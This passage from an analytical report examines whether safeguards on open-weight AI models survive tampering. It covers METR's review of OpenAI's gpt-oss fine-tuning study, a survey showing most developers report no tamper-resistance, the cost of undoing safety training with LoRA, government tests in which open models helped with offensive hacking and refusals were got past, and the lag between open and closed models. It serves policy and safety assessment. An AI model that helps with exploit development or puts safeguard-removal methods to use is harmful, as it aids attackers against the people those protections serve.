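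METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed the method under a non-disclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations and judged that OpenAI had at least partly addressed the six most urgent. One recommendation led OpenAI to add the training on faulty procedures. METR had pressed for this because o3 already beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, so the final classification could depend heavily on the fourth, which tests finding errors in procedures.

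METR's main remaining concern was the threshold for High capability. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but didn't disclose them or the reasons for them. Outsiders can therefore compare the model's scores with those of o3 and human experts, but can't check how close the model came to the High threshold.

### How close this comes to a well-funded attacker

OpenAI's staff knew the model, used the training software behind the company's own reasoning models, and had in-house biology data and a stronger model to generate more. Even a rich attacker might lack some of these advantages, since a million dollars can't readily buy them all. The study is therefore the best available stand-in for a well-funded attacker's skill.

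The study is a weaker stand-in for the attacker's budget. It reports the hypothetical attacker's budget but not the total GPU-hours or tokens used in training, so nobody can reliably tell where the attack falls between a hobbyist's and a state-level group's. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, whereas a government programme might continue for years.

The researchers also did no further pretraining, for which a very large budget would be most useful. They mostly rewarded the model for using what it already knew. They suggest that further pretraining, for example on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might increase its abilities more. However, a comparison with o4-mini showed little sign that reducing the biology data had weakened the model. One percent of the model's training compute would be 4.9 × 10²² operations, enough to process a lot of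 scientific text if the attacker could obtain it.

METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than those in the threat model. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the weights. Such a company could do the expensive part of an attack without intending harm, and others could download the result.

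OpenAI had trained gpt-oss-120b to refuse unsafe requests and had reduced some of its biology training data, but had not reported training it to resist fine-tuning. The attack easily removed the refusals, so a poor score afterwards is evidence that the model couldn't learn the task, not that a safeguard held.

### What other developers report

Casper and colleagues examined the documentation of ten model families released between January and October 2025. They chose the most downloaded release from each of the ten organisations with the most downloads on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing models.

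| Safeguard or test | Families whose documentation mentions it |
|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 of 10 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 of 10 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 of 10 (gpt-oss) |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 of 10 |
| Tracing copies and altered versions | 0 of 10 |

Some of the six descriptions of data selection were at most three sentences long, and some covered training after the main pretraining stage, where filtering is less likely to keep knowledge out of the model. Casper and colleagues caution that a developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it. Their survey also predates the leading releases of 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so it can't show whether those models' developers followed OpenAI's example.

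In government tests of some newer open-weight models, safeguards did little to stop the models from helping with hacking. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which describes its tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, as "largely unimpeded by safeguards". DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past these refusals without altering the weights. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that it helped with exploit development and offensive hacking without objection.

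These tests measured hacking ability and don't show how any of the three models would respond to harmful fine-tuning. But if a model performs offensive hacking tasks as released, an attacker doesn't need to remove its refusals for those tasks. Tamper-resistant training that only preserved the original behaviour would therefore not prevent misuse for those tasks. The result doesn't carry over to biology, where a developer may have trained the same model to refuse much more often.

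### Altered models and the price of making them

Casper and colleagues report thousands of text models with disabled safeguards. Wallace and colleagues cite examples published by companies, so hobbyists are not the only source. Researchers have also found versions trained for malicious tasks, not just to stop refusing requests.

The clearest documented harm involves image models. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material.

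*LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training from Llama 2-Chat 70B*, the source of the 2023 price of less than $200, reports that the original model refused 618 of 783 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model refused 3. Scores on two tests of general ability rose by one percentage point each. The price included GPU rental but not the time of the engineer who did most of the work, which would probably have cost more.

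While that research was under way, other people released versions of Llama 2 that complied with most harmful requests. Most of them started from the base model, which Meta also published, so they had no safety training to undo. If a developer defends its chat model but also releases an undefended base model, attackers can avoid the defense in the same way.

Casper and colleagues' 2026 figure of tens of dollars is an estimate of computing costs, while the 2023 figure comes from an attack that researchers carried out. The models and methods differ, so the two figures don't establish a precise trend, but both are within a hobbyist's budget.

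Using a model can cost more than unlocking it. AISI estimates that a simulated hacking run of 100 million tokens costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 study in which GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the fixes. An attacker pays to unlock a model only once, so even if a defence raised the price of unlocking to $20,000, that would add only $200 to each of 100 attacks.

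### How long a defence on one model matters

The lag between closed and open models gives a rough idea of how soon an attacker could switch to an equally useful undefended model.

| Measurement | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|
| General ability, Epoch AI, October 2025 | about 3 months |
| General ability, Epoch AI, since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, AISI, models from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
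| Hacking, AISI, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, Epoch AI, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures apply most directly to a stolen closed model, or to an open-weight model as capable as the best closed ones. If every such model had a perfect defence, an attacker could expect to find an undefended substitute within about four to seven months. For hacking, this estimate assumes that new open models remain as willing to help as those AISI tested.

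Converting a gap in ability into months is imprecise. Epoch AI's average lag of four months corresponds to 8 points on its index, which Epoch compares to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out more than eight months apart. An attacker who needs a model as good as GPT-5.5 may therefore have to wait longer than four months.

Large jumps in closed models' abilities could also lengthen the time open models take to match them. Two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the biggest increases in hacking ability that AISI has observed since it began testing. AISI cautions that its July result doesn't predict whether open models will match these two as quickly. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking at its release, but significantly weaker than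 the strongest closed American models. However, AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

A defence on an ordinary open-weight model may help only until a similarly capable open model is released, which can happen within weeks. GLM-5.1 came out on 7 April 2026 and scores 149.9 on Epoch AI's index. Kimi K2.6, also open-weight, followed 13 days later and scores 151.6. The margins of error are wider than the difference, so an attacker might have found either model good enough. In hacking, GLM-5.2 led the open models in June, and Kimi K3 then outperformed it. A defence on any one of these models would have protected a lead of weeks or a few months. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI found in its own tests that close substitutes for it in biology already existed.

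The wait could be longer for hobbyists, who may not have the hardware to run the best open models. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. Unless hobbyists could rent the hardware to run a large model, a defence on that model would not affect them, because they would have to wait for a smaller one anyway.

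Even a lag of a few months can be useful. AISI regards it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses. But a defence would have to survive that long. Qi and colleagues published their retest of TAR about four months after the first TAR paper. An attacker might need more or less time than those researchers, but a defence that lasts only about four months could fail at about the same time as the model loses its lead.

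### Misuse that would leave no trace

The altered models that researchers can count are mostly ones that somebody chose to publish. A state-level group would have good reason to keep its version secret, as would a criminal group that doesn't want to help competitors. AISI points out that people can run copies of open models on private systems, where they can't be monitored. If a group stole the weights, even the developer might not know about the theft.

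A lack of visible cases is therefore weak evidence that well-funded attackers aren't altering models. Suppose outsiders had a 1% chance of detecting each case, independent of the others. If 50 groups had each altered a model for serious misuse, the chance that outsiders would detect none of them would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%.

Even openly shared models are hard to trace. Casper and colleagues estimate that mapping the ancestry of every model on a platform such as Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons with current methods. Developers can watermark a model, but common changes such as fine-tuning, merging and quantization can make existing watermarks undetectable. Investigators who find a harmful text or program might also be unable to tell which model, if any, helped produce it.

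Better tracking of altered copies alone wouldn't show whether defences work, because no developer of the ten model families in the 2025 survey reported using tamper-resistant training. Even if some had, altered copies of their models could be rare because attackers chose models that were easier to alter.
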